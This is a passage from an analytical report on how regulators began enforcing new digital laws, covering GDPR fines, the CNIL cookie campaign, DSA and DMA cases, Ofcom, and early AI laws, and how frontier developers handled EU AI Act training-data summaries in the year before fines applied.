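| 2020 | 6 | €0.8m | Twitter, €0.45m | €0.8m |
| 2021 | 5 | €225.3m | WhatsApp, €225m | €0.3m |
| 2022 | 8 | €1,077.6m | Instagram, €405m | €17.6m |
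| 2023 | 7 | €1,551.8m | Meta, €1,200m | €1.3m |
| 2024 | 5 | €652.1m | LinkedIn, €310m | €0.04m |
| 2025 | 4 | €530.8m | TikTok, €530m | €0.1m |

The number of fines Ireland imposed barely changed from year to year, while their annual total rose from less than €1 million to more than €1.5 billion and then fell by two-thirds. Only 6% of the overall amount came in the GDPR's first four years, up to May 2022. Three of the 35 fines, for Meta, TikTok and Instagram, make up more than half of the overall amount, and Meta's companies together account for about 71%. The overall amount in 2026 could easily give the impression that Irish enforcement had been severe throughout, although it would have seemed negligible at the end of 2020.

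The law firm DLA Piper counted €1.78 billion in fines across Europe in the year to January 2024, 14% more than the year before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland’s DPC tops table on GDPR fines* (2024). Meta's €1.2 billion fine made up two-thirds of that total. Without it, the total would have fallen by about 63% from the previous year.

Fines are also a small part of what these authorities do. In 2025 the Irish authority received 16,160 new cases and concluded 208 cross-border complaints, but it finished only four large inquiries, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. France's CNIL now imposes sanctions more often, with 87 in 2024 compared with 11 in 2018. It also sent 180 formal notices in 2024. But it published only 12 of the 87 sanction decisions, which made it hard for other companies to learn from the rest.

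## Did the GDPR's slow start win cooperation or cost credibility?

Lists of fines don't show whether companies changed their practices. Researchers have measured this mostly on websites, where an outsider can see which other companies a page contacts, how many cookies it sets (small files stored in a visitor's browser, often for tracking) and whether its consent banner has a button for refusing cookies.

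### A rush at the deadline

Websites reacted sharply when the GDPR began to apply. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018 and counted the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising networks, that each site used. A week after the deadline, sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and three-quarters of that drop came within two days of it. The share of sites with a consent banner rose from 39% to 62%, according to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024).

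The threat of fines probably explains much of this, because the GDPR changed the penalties far more than the duties. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) describes the previous law as very similar in concept and form, although the GDPR set a stricter standard for consent. Websites had widely ignored the older cookie rules. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) cites a study in which 49% of sites placed cookies before getting consent, and the share in breach stayed constant over four years.

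Johnson and colleagues also found that sites with a small share of EU users cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. They suggest this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine to serve them. Maximum fines under the AI Act depend on worldwide turnover too.

By the end of 2018, sites were again using as many suppliers overall as before the deadline, though still 6% fewer advertising suppliers. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found that tracking on EU news and media sites also recovered within months.

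Websites may have returned to their old level of supplier use because they noticed that nobody was fining them. But their use of suppliers had been growing for years, so the return may hide a lasting effect of the law. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with a control group. Tracking increased in both groups, but the law left each publisher with about four (15%) fewer trackers than it would otherwise have had. The true effect may be larger, because *European privacy law and global markets for data*, which followed more than 110,000 sites, found that even sites for audiences outside the EU reduced their connections to technology providers.

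The rebound also came too early for sites to have judged the regulators on their record, since regulators could hardly have finished a careful case by then. Johnson and colleagues did find that sites under stricter national regulators cut more suppliers at first, and that sites under less strict ones rebounded more. That fits the idea that enforcement matters, but they present it only as a correlation, since strict and lenient countries differ in other ways.

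### The French cookie campaign

The French authority, the CNIL, later ran a campaign on cookies that went from guidance to warnings to fines. The CNIL relied on the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that requires websites to get consent before they store non-essential cookies. The directive uses the GDPR's definition of consent but not its lead-authority system, so the CNIL could act against any company whose website had users in France, including those that Ireland supervised under the GDPR.

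| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The CNIL plans to let sites keep old-style notices, which treat scrolling as consent, for about a year |
| 1 October 2020 | It publishes new guidelines and a recommendation, and gives sites six months to adapt |
| December 2020 | It fines Google €100m and Amazon €35m over cookies |
| 31 March 2021 | The adaptation period ends |
| May 2021 | It sends formal notices to 20 organisations |
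| Summer 2021 | It sends notices to 40 more |
| December 2021 | It sends notices to 30 more |
| 31 December 2021 | It fines Google €150m and Facebook €60m, and announces this in January 2022 |

The CNIL's adaptation period covered only new requirements, such as making cookies as easy to refuse as to accept. In December 2020, the CNIL fined companies for breaching older duties, including the duty to ask users before placing cookies. Other companies could therefore see during the adaptation period that the CNIL was willing to fine.

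Many sites were still in breach when the period ended. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that the authority carried out 125 online checks and sent 94 notices, or about three notices for every four checks. However, the CNIL had picked popular sites rather than a random sample.

The notices worked much better than the guidance had. CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* warned that organisations could be fined up to 2% of turnover if they did not respond. Most of the 40 organisations in the summer batch corrected their practices soon afterwards, according to National Law Review's *Cookies and CNIL*. The CNIL closed all three batches after the sites had complied, which implies that every notified organisation eventually did. Formal notices had no visible effect on the American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, but fines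 were rare among those mills, while the French organisations had seen two very large ones a few months earlier.

The CNIL began sanction proceedings against some of the largest digital companies without first sending them such a notice, reasoning that they must have known about the change and had ample resources to adapt. It was not entirely consistent, since the summer batch of notices included four major digital platforms.

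Google and Facebook had three months to comply with the new rules. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Facebook's parent company made similar changes outside France. The CNIL had issued these fines nine months after the adaptation period ended, whereas Ireland's large GDPR cases took two to seven years. But the French cases were simpler, because anyone could see that the banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them.

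### Did the guidance or the fines change other websites?

The CNIL measured how many third-party cookies the 1,000 most popular sites in France placed before a visitor had made any choice. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share placing more than six fell from 24% to 12%, and the share placing none rose from 20% to 29%. The CNIL was evaluating its own campaign and had no comparison group. The period also includes the deadline, the notices and the largest fines, so the figures can't show which step worked.

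Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They checked whether visitors could refuse cookies on archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries, at 25 dates from September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% to 31%.

Researchers found that the number of French sites offering a way to refuse did not clearly jump after the CNIL's recommendation or the end of the adaptation period, but did after the fines on Google and Facebook. By March 2022, 16% more sites offered one, and a further 22% did by September. Most of these sites had received neither a fine nor, presumably, a notice, so this is the best available evidence that fining a few technology companies over data handling changes what others do.

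The French result is still far from proof. It comes from only 81 sites, so one site changing its banner moves the share by more than a percentage point. The CNIL sent its last batch of notices in the same month it decided the fines. Reject buttons also spread elsewhere in Europe in 2022, though more slowly. The archives missed about half of all banners, and one of the researchers works at the CNIL.

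The CNIL's earlier €50 million fine on Google, in January 2019, had no comparable effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* found no jump in the number of sites adopting consent banners around that date, although many sites already had one, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The 2019 fine was also harder to learn from because it concerned how clearly Google explained its use of data and whether its users' consent was valid. Another company could easily believe that its own explanations were better, whereas after January 2022 it only had to check whether its banner had a reject button.

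The fines seem to have influenced mainly the companies that could expect to be fined themselves. Many websites buy ready-made banners from specialist suppliers, and Dimova and colleagues found that these suppliers hardly reacted. Regulators usually pursued website owners, and it was the owners who changed the settings.

Comparing countries gives a different impression of guidance:

| Country | Guidance on banners | Cookie cases | Fines | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 |
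|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2020 | 15 | none listed | 61% |
| Spain | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 74 | €37m | 43% |
| Slovakia | none listed | none listed | none listed | 43% |
| France | 2020 | 43 | €645m | 42% |
| Ireland | 2020 | 4 | €225m | 40% |
| Poland | none listed | 2 | €0.04m | 20% |
| Lithuania | none listed | none listed | none listed | 14% |

Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42). Total fines look even less informative, since Denmark had the highest compliance and no fines. But the data are crude, because the researchers found cases by searching summaries for the word "cookie", and the Irish total appears to be the WhatsApp fine, which was not about cookies. A country that publishes guidance may also have an active regulator or a public that cares more about privacy,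 so the correlation does not show that guidance caused the compliance.

The French and European results can both be right. The guidance described a lawful banner, but many websites did not act on it until the CNIL fined someone. Without the guidance, they would have found it harder to work out what the fine meant for them.

A private group also got results with warnings. Before filing formal complaints with regulators, noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy complaints, wrote in May 2021 to about 500 websites that used OneTrust's cookie banners. The sites knew exactly what was wrong and what would happen next, and 42% had fixed the problems by August, though more than half did not comply in time.

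Even large fines did not secure lasting compliance with cookie rules. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices*, the regulator fined both the fashion retailer SHEIN (€150 million) and Google over cookies in September 2025. This was at least Google's third cookie fine from the CNIL.

### Was Ireland slow by choice?

The main dispute about GDPR enforcement concerns Ireland, because its regulator leads cases involving so many of the largest technology companies. In a resolution of 25 March 2021, the European Parliament complained that Ireland closed most cases with a settlement rather than a sanction, and that cases referred to it in 2018 had not yet reached a draft decision. Later that year the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The privacy group noyb filed complaints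 on the day the GDPR began to apply and waited more than four years for the resulting fines on Facebook and Instagram.

The Irish regulator replied that such counts overlooked the many complaints it had resolved amicably, and that decisions against companies with large legal teams had to be thorough enough to survive in court. The European Commission could have taken Ireland to the Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law. It declined, saying it had no evidence of any failure, and in 2023 proposed new procedural rules instead.

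Both sides were partly right. Ireland was lenient by choice in at least some cases, since it proposed a much smaller fine for WhatsApp than the other authorities would accept, and no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. But leniency does not explain why a draft decision took two years to write. Courts later found fault with Luxembourg's fine on Amazon and Ireland's orders against TikTok, which gives some support to the regulator's caution.

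A shortage of staff explains part of the delay across Europe. In a 2020 survey cited by Johnson and colleagues, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked enough people, money or technical resources. Agencies have an interest in reporting shortages, but they were also taking on a new law and many complaints with budgets that governments had set. This kind of delay continues until governments pay for more staff.

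Cross-border procedure added to the delay. National authorities followed different rules on matters such as which complaints to accept, and McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* says these differences hindered cooperation. But they cannot have been the main cause of delay in every case, since some purely Irish cases were just as slow.

Untested law slows the first cases most, because later cases can rely on the judgments from earlier ones. Appeals come after the decision to fine, so they mainly delay payment and compliance with orders. They can also delay other cases if the regulator waits for a court to settle a question they share.

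The reason for a regulator's slow start matters to a company deciding whether to comply, because it affects how likely a fine is and how soon it might come. A regulator that has chosen to hold back can start issuing fines quickly, but one without enough investigators cannot. If outsiders cannot tell the two apart, an overworked regulator may gain a reputation for weakness.

Evidence that patience won the cooperation of the largest companies is hard to find. They challenged nearly all the large fines in court, although they might have done so under any policy, given the sums. A fine does not have to end cooperation. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* gives the example of Vodafone, which cooperated with the regulator, improved its processes and paid. Guidance and notices clearly helped many ordinary organisations comply, but the French campaign achieved this while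 the CNIL was also imposing large fines.

### What the 2025 procedural regulation changes

The EU responded to the delays with the European Parliament and Council's 2025 regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, which covers only cross-border cases. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, but its procedures will apply only to cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*.

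The lead authority will have to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months of accepting a case. Disagreements about what to investigate should then come up early, rather than after the lead authority has spent years on a draft. If the authorities still cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the Board decides.

The lead authority must submit its draft decision within 12 months in simple cases and 15 months in others. It can extend the 15-month limit once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Authorities can also close a complaint about an individual's rights, such as access to data, once the company has fixed the problem, if the complainant does not object.

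A decision made after the deadline is still valid, but the delay can count against the authority if a complainant goes to court over its inaction. If the lead authority misses even the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can take provisional measures in its own country. The Board will have to publish yearly figures on the cases opened and closed, their average length and the fines imposed.

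The new limits would have mattered in some of the slowest cases, but not all. Ireland's two years on the WhatsApp draft would have exceeded the basic limit but not the extended one. A difficult case could still take about three years if the regulator used the full 27 months for a draft and the objections and dispute then took eight months, as they did with WhatsApp. The regulation also doesn't speed up appeals or the collection of fines.

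### From the CNIL to the AI Office

Like the CNIL in its cookie campaign, the AI Office can act without going through a lead authority, so it will not be able to blame cross-border procedure if its cases take as long as Ireland's. But it could face the same shortage of specialists and the same well-funded opponents, with even less case law to rely on.

The Commission has no deadline like the new 15-month limit, only a limitation period for fines. The AI Office could set itself a target for finishing cases and publish how long they take, which would help outsiders tell a slow investigation from an abandoned one.

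The French campaign is evidence for starting with guidance and then enforcing from a fixed date, as long as the regulator checks compliance soon after that date. It is weaker evidence for giving frontier developers a long period of warnings, because the CNIL sent notices mainly to banks, shops, public bodies and other organisations for which cookies were a side issue. The CNIL thought the largest technology companies already knew the rules and could afford to follow them. The same is true of every leading AI developer, and the CNIL fined two of them, Google and Meta.

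The comparison works only for duties that are as easy to check as a reject button, such as publishing a training-data summary. If the Commission began with a fine for poor safety testing, the result might resemble the CNIL's 2019 fine on Google, which was large and widely reported but gave other companies little guidance on what they had to change.

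## How have other new digital and AI regulators begun?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent for the AI Office than the GDPR, because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest online platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) describes the steps in *Digital Services Act*: requests for information, an investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform can avoid the fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision. The duties began to apply to the first group of large platforms in late August 2023, and the Commission could enforce them from the start.

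### Two years of requests before the first fine

The European Commission's first listed DSA action was a request for information to the social network X on 12 October 2023, about seven weeks after the duties took effect. Meta and TikTok received requests a week later. On 18 December the Commission opened proceedings against X. In January 2024 it asked 17 services at once how they gave researchers access to data and set a three-week deadline for replies, according to EUbusiness. In 2024 it sent about 100 requests and opened nine proceedings, according to Euronews (2025).

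Christoph argues that platforms "recalibrated" when they saw this activity, although no fine came in the first year. He offers no measurements, and the record is mixed. LinkedIn received a request about targeted advertising in March 2024. Less than three months later, in June, it announced without facing any proceedings that advertisers could no longer target EU users by the groups those users had joined.

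Meta's handling of scam advertisements suggests the opposite. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission alleged in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission had opened the proceedings in April 2024, so if its preliminary findings hold, two and a half years of investigation did not bring adequate protection against scams.

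Many requests have led to no visible action. By November 2026 the Commission had sent three requests to Amazon and five to YouTube without opening proceedings against either. Other companies cannot tell whether the answers satisfied the Commission or whether it had no staff to spare.

### TikTok gives way in a week

The fastest result came from a threat to stop a product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. The European Commission requested information on 17 April. Five days later it opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme, and two days after that TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise of permanent withdrawal binding. This was the first DSA case to close, 105 days after it opened, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently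 withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

The case was unusually easy for the Commission. TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the law requires before such a launch, so the Commission did not have to argue that an assessment was inadequate. The programme was also new and ran in only two countries, so TikTok lost little by giving it up. A frontier developer would fight much harder over its main model.

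### Settlements and fines

The table counts from the platform's first request for information, except for TikTok Lite, where it counts from the request about that app.

| Case | Outcome | Time since first request |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Binding commitments, August 2024 | under 4 months |
| AliExpress, most concerns | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 1 year 7 months |
| Temu, risk assessment | €200m fine, May 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
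| X, transparency | €120m fine, December 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| TikTok, record of advertisements | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | €550m fine, July 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| Meta, reporting tools | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 3 years 1 month |

Commitments were not reliably quicker than fines. Meta's took the longest of all, though the change is simple. Users will reach the tools for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), and Meta has another four months to introduce this. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that the deal averts a fine but leaves other problems unsolved, such as unjustified account suspensions.

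Commitments have more force under the DSA than under the AI Act, because breaking them is itself a breach that can lead to a fine. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, must also report regularly to an independent trustee, who reports to the Commission each year. On the day it accepted those commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the concerns they did not cover. By splitting the case, the Commission secured some changes a year before the fine.

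On 5 December 2025 the Commission settled with TikTok and fined X, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Both cases involved the duty of large platforms to keep a public record of the advertisements they show. TikTok promised to include the full advertisement with its links, and to update the record faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The two outcomes resemble the pattern Ayres and Braithwaite describe, but the cases aren't directly comparable, because the Commission also found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were verified and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

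### What X changed after its fine

X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other breaches, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. In March 2026, around the first deadline, X proposed changes to the checkmark, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's X proposes verification fix to resolve €120M EU dispute, report* (2026).

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising record, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission clarified several points and accepted it anyway (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and will then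 be audited. Researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for access that the law has required since August 2023.

At first, other platforms could learn little from the case beyond the press release. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission did not publish the decision when it imposed the fine, and that the text became public only when a US House of Representatives committee released it in late January 2026. The Commission's list now links to the decision. A regulator that wants other companies to learn from a fine should publish its reasons the same day, with the confidential parts removed.

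### Fines for a poor risk assessment

The fine on Temu, another Chinese marketplace, is the most useful precedent for the AI Act's safety duties because it punished an inadequate risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping, underestimated how often its customers would meet illegal goods, and failed to examine properly whether its recommendations spread them. To show this, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products, and a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

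Temu's fine shows that the Commission will judge the quality of a company's risk assessment. AI developers have a similar duty to assess systemic risks, and the Commission could use its own evaluation of a model as it used the test purchases in Temu's case. But it is much harder to show that a model has a dangerous ability which the developer's tests missed than to show that a charger is unsafe, so the fine does not show that the Commission can judge an assessment of a frontier model.

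X's case took three months longer than Temu's, even though anyone could look at X's checkmark and its record of advertisements, so the visibility of a breach did not determine how long a case took. X's case probably took longer because it was the first DSA case to end in a fine and because fining an American company was politically risky.

The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. This is the largest fine under the DSA so far, but it is below the legal maximum, and the Commission counted the law's newness in the company's favour, according to PPC Land (2026). The first fines under the AI Act could be reduced for the same reason. AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

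The Commission has since challenged the central features of larger platforms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes preliminary findings on infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations at TikTok and Meta. These features bring in far more money than a rewards programme in two countries, so the cases will be a better test of whether large companies give in before they are fined.

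Companies have also gone to court over whether the strictest rules apply to them. Amazon and Zalando lost such cases in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to Peers. AI developers might likewise contest a finding that their model carries systemic risk.

If the AI Office followed the DSA timetable, counting from 2 August 2026, it would send its first request by mid-September, open proceedings in late November and impose its first fine in November 2028. Christoph points out that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. The DSA and the AI Act now overlap, since the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. OpenAI will answer to the Commission for ChatGPT under the DSA and for the underlying models under the AI Act.

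### The Digital Markets Act

The Commission moved faster under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest digital companies treat rivals and users. The duties took effect on 7 March 2024. Eighteen days later the Commission opened proceedings against Alphabet, Apple and Meta and ordered several companies to preserve documents. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data for advertising.

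The first DMA fines came 13 months after the duties began, half the time the first DSA fine took. The DMA sets the Commission a target of 12 months from opening a case to deciding it. The DMA's duties are also more specific than the DSA's, and much of the evidence against Apple was in its own contracts with developers.

Meta and Apple both changed their practices in stages. Meta introduced an option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, after the preliminary findings but before the fine, and agreed in December 2025 to offer a further choice. Apple rewrote its rules in June 2025, as its 60-day deadline expired, but added new fees and challenged the fine in court. On the day it issued the fines, the Commission also closed a separate case about Apple's browser settings without a penalty because Apple had already changed them, which showed other companies that correcting a breach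 could avoid a penalty.

### Ofcom starts with small services

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Under its enforcement guidance, Ofcom chooses cases by the risk of harm, their strategic importance and the resources they need. Before the duties took effect, it promised to help services comply but to act early against flagrant breaches.

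Ofcom demanded risk assessments from selected services in early March 2025, two weeks before the main duties on illegal content took effect. In October it fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for ignoring such a demand. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A regulator can impose this kind of fine quickly because it does not have to judge how good the company's safety measures are.

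Slaughter and May reported that Ofcom's largest fine by early December 2025 was £1 million, on AVS Group, which runs pornography sites. Ofcom also got results from investigations alone. Some file-sharing services installed software to detect known images of child abuse, while others blocked British users. Blocking users protects people in Britain, but it falls well short of the cooperation that responsive regulation aims for.

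These cases showed that Ofcom would use its powers, but were weaker evidence of how it would treat a company with a large legal team. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, an AI model built into the network. The Commission opened its own DSA investigation of Grok two weeks later.

### Three AI laws with much smaller fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that neglects the safety duty can be fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem.

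The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. During that time it would give advice, impose no fines and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. This is forbearance, because the Act already allows fines. The pause on fines hardly matters to a frontier developer, since a $20,000 fine, even if it were certain, would cost less than a few days of serious safety testing. Orders and bad publicity are more credible threats, but the ministry gave up much of the threat of orders by promising so few investigations.

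California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

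SB 53 has no grace period and does not require a warning before a penalty. The attorney general's office enforces it alongside many other laws, and may never build the close working relationship with developers that responsive regulation depends on. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own published plan, so the attorney general can sometimes compare two documents instead of arguing about the state of the art. The drawback is that developers can comply more easily with a vague plan.

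New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and report on them each year, but the attorney general enforces the law in court. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed. Even a $3 million fine would not by itself deter a company that saves €20 million a year by neglecting a duty.

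### How the first moves compare

The table measures time from the day each regime's main duties took effect. None of these laws has a statutory delay like the AI Act's. New York gives developers a year to prepare, but the duties begin only when that year ends. For the three AI laws, the table gives the date from which a fine is possible.

| Regime | Statutory delay | First formal demand | First fine | Target of the first fine |
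|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | None | After 7 weeks | After 2 years 3 months | X, €120m |
| Digital Markets Act | None | After 18 days | After 13 months | Apple, €500m, and Meta, €200m |
| UK Online Safety Act | None | 2 weeks before | After 7 months | 4chan, £20,000 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None, but a grace period of at least a year | Only in exceptional cases during the grace period | Possible from January 2027 at the earliest | – |
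| California, SB 53 | None | Reporting duties apply without a demand | Possible since January 2026 | – |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Duties begin in January 2027 | Possible from January 2027 | – |

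## What did developers do during the year without penalties?

The AI Act delayed fines by a year, which shows how frontier developers treat duties that nobody can yet enforce. None of the other digital laws had such a period. From August 2025 the Act bound every provider that released a new model, and all of them knew they could be fined from August 2026. A company that cared only about fines would have done little at first and complied shortly before that date, since it was doubtful that the Commission could ever fine it for a breach that had ended by then. A company that wanted good relations with the AI Office would have started earlier.

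### Who signed the Code

The European Commission offered companies that signed the Code of Practice fewer requests for information and possibly smaller fines. It also offered them less administrative work and more "legal certainty and trust", according to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In its questions and answers, the Commission accepted that signatories might need time to carry out every measure, such as those on cybersecurity, because the Code was so new. During the first year, it would treat signatories that had not fully carried out the Code as acting in good faith.

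Most of these benefits, such as fewer formal requests and lower fines, could not take effect during the year because the Commission could not yet send requests or impose fines. In August 2025, signing was mainly a way to get better treatment later.

Some 26 companies had signed the European Commission's AI Code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that these companies had a choice, although a company outside the Code could expect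 closer scrutiny.

By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies, plus xAI. Accexible, for example, had appeared on an earlier list but was no longer there. The Commission gives no reasons for such changes. The leading developers that signed in 2025 were all still listed, Meta was still missing, and none of the big Chinese developers were included.

A signature is weak evidence of what a developer actually did, because the AI Office had agreed in advance to tolerate incomplete compliance for a year. Compliance with some of the duties can be checked more directly.

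### Training-data summaries came late

Whether developers published summaries of their training data is the clearest measure of their compliance during the year, because anyone can check it. Open Future, a European digital policy group, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three companies had released new models without the required summary, although all three had signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* later found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The Commission also questioned whether leading companies met the duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

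In a personal blog post written when Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship model, Maynard found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the AI Office's template either. They instead described their training data in a paragraph alongside other model documentation. Maynard noted that some missing summaries were lawful because older models have a later deadline. That deadline does not apply to the new models in Open Future's complaint.

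More providers had published summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported finding 39 summaries, many of them from providers that had not published one before.

| Developer | Earlier checks | 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No summary | A summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol |
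| Google | No summary | Single summaries for whole families of models |
| xAI | No summary | A summary for Grok |
| Anthropic | A paragraph of prose | Separate summaries for different models |
| Mistral | A paragraph of prose | Separate summaries for different models |

The Lab thought that another 20 models lacked a summary, not counting those with the 2027 deadline. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models. It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke the law over Sol, which may not need its own summary if it is a modified version of Luna. The Lab found a summary from MiniMax but none from other Chinese providers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

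The Lab graded 38 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness against the text of the Act and the explanatory note to the template. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Under the template, providers should name the websites they have crawled (copied automatically), but none did. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without identifying the version, so an author cannot find out whether that version contained a particular page. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did.

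The Lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The grades are preliminary and cannot show what providers intended. A D for usefulness also does not mean that a provider broke the law, and some of the vagueness comes from the template, which allows broad ranges where Open Future had wanted exact figures. Omitting an item plainly listed in the template, such as the websites, is harder to excuse.

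The late rush resembles what websites did when the GDPR began to apply, but it is more informative because the GDPR's duties and fines started on the same day. Under the AI Act, the duty began a year before the fines, and most of the leading developers seem to have published their summaries closer to the start of the fines. This is the best evidence from the year that they responded to the prospect of fines more than to the duty alone.

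Other explanations are possible. The AI Office published its template only in late July 2025, and providers may have needed months to collect the information. Earlier checks may also have missed some summaries. The Lab found the summaries very hard to locate, and came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. That law could have made developers collect the information, though it gave them no reason to use the EU's template.

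### Copyright questions that went unanswered

Before it had formal powers, the Commission informally asked developers how they complied with EU copyright law, and some did not answer. Its first formal requests went to developers that had not answered or had not published a training-data summary, as the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained to Euractiv in late August 2026 (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

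Ignoring an informal question suggests less goodwill than publishing a thin summary, because a company that isn't ready to answer can still reply that it needs more time. But Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether they were leading developers or small ones with no legal department.

The summaries that providers did publish contained little about copyright. According to the AI Accountability Lab, providers rarely explained how they kept up with requests from rightholders, or what they did if someone took down a public dataset they had used. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Publishers cannot easily block a crawler without knowing its name.

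### Safety duties are harder to check

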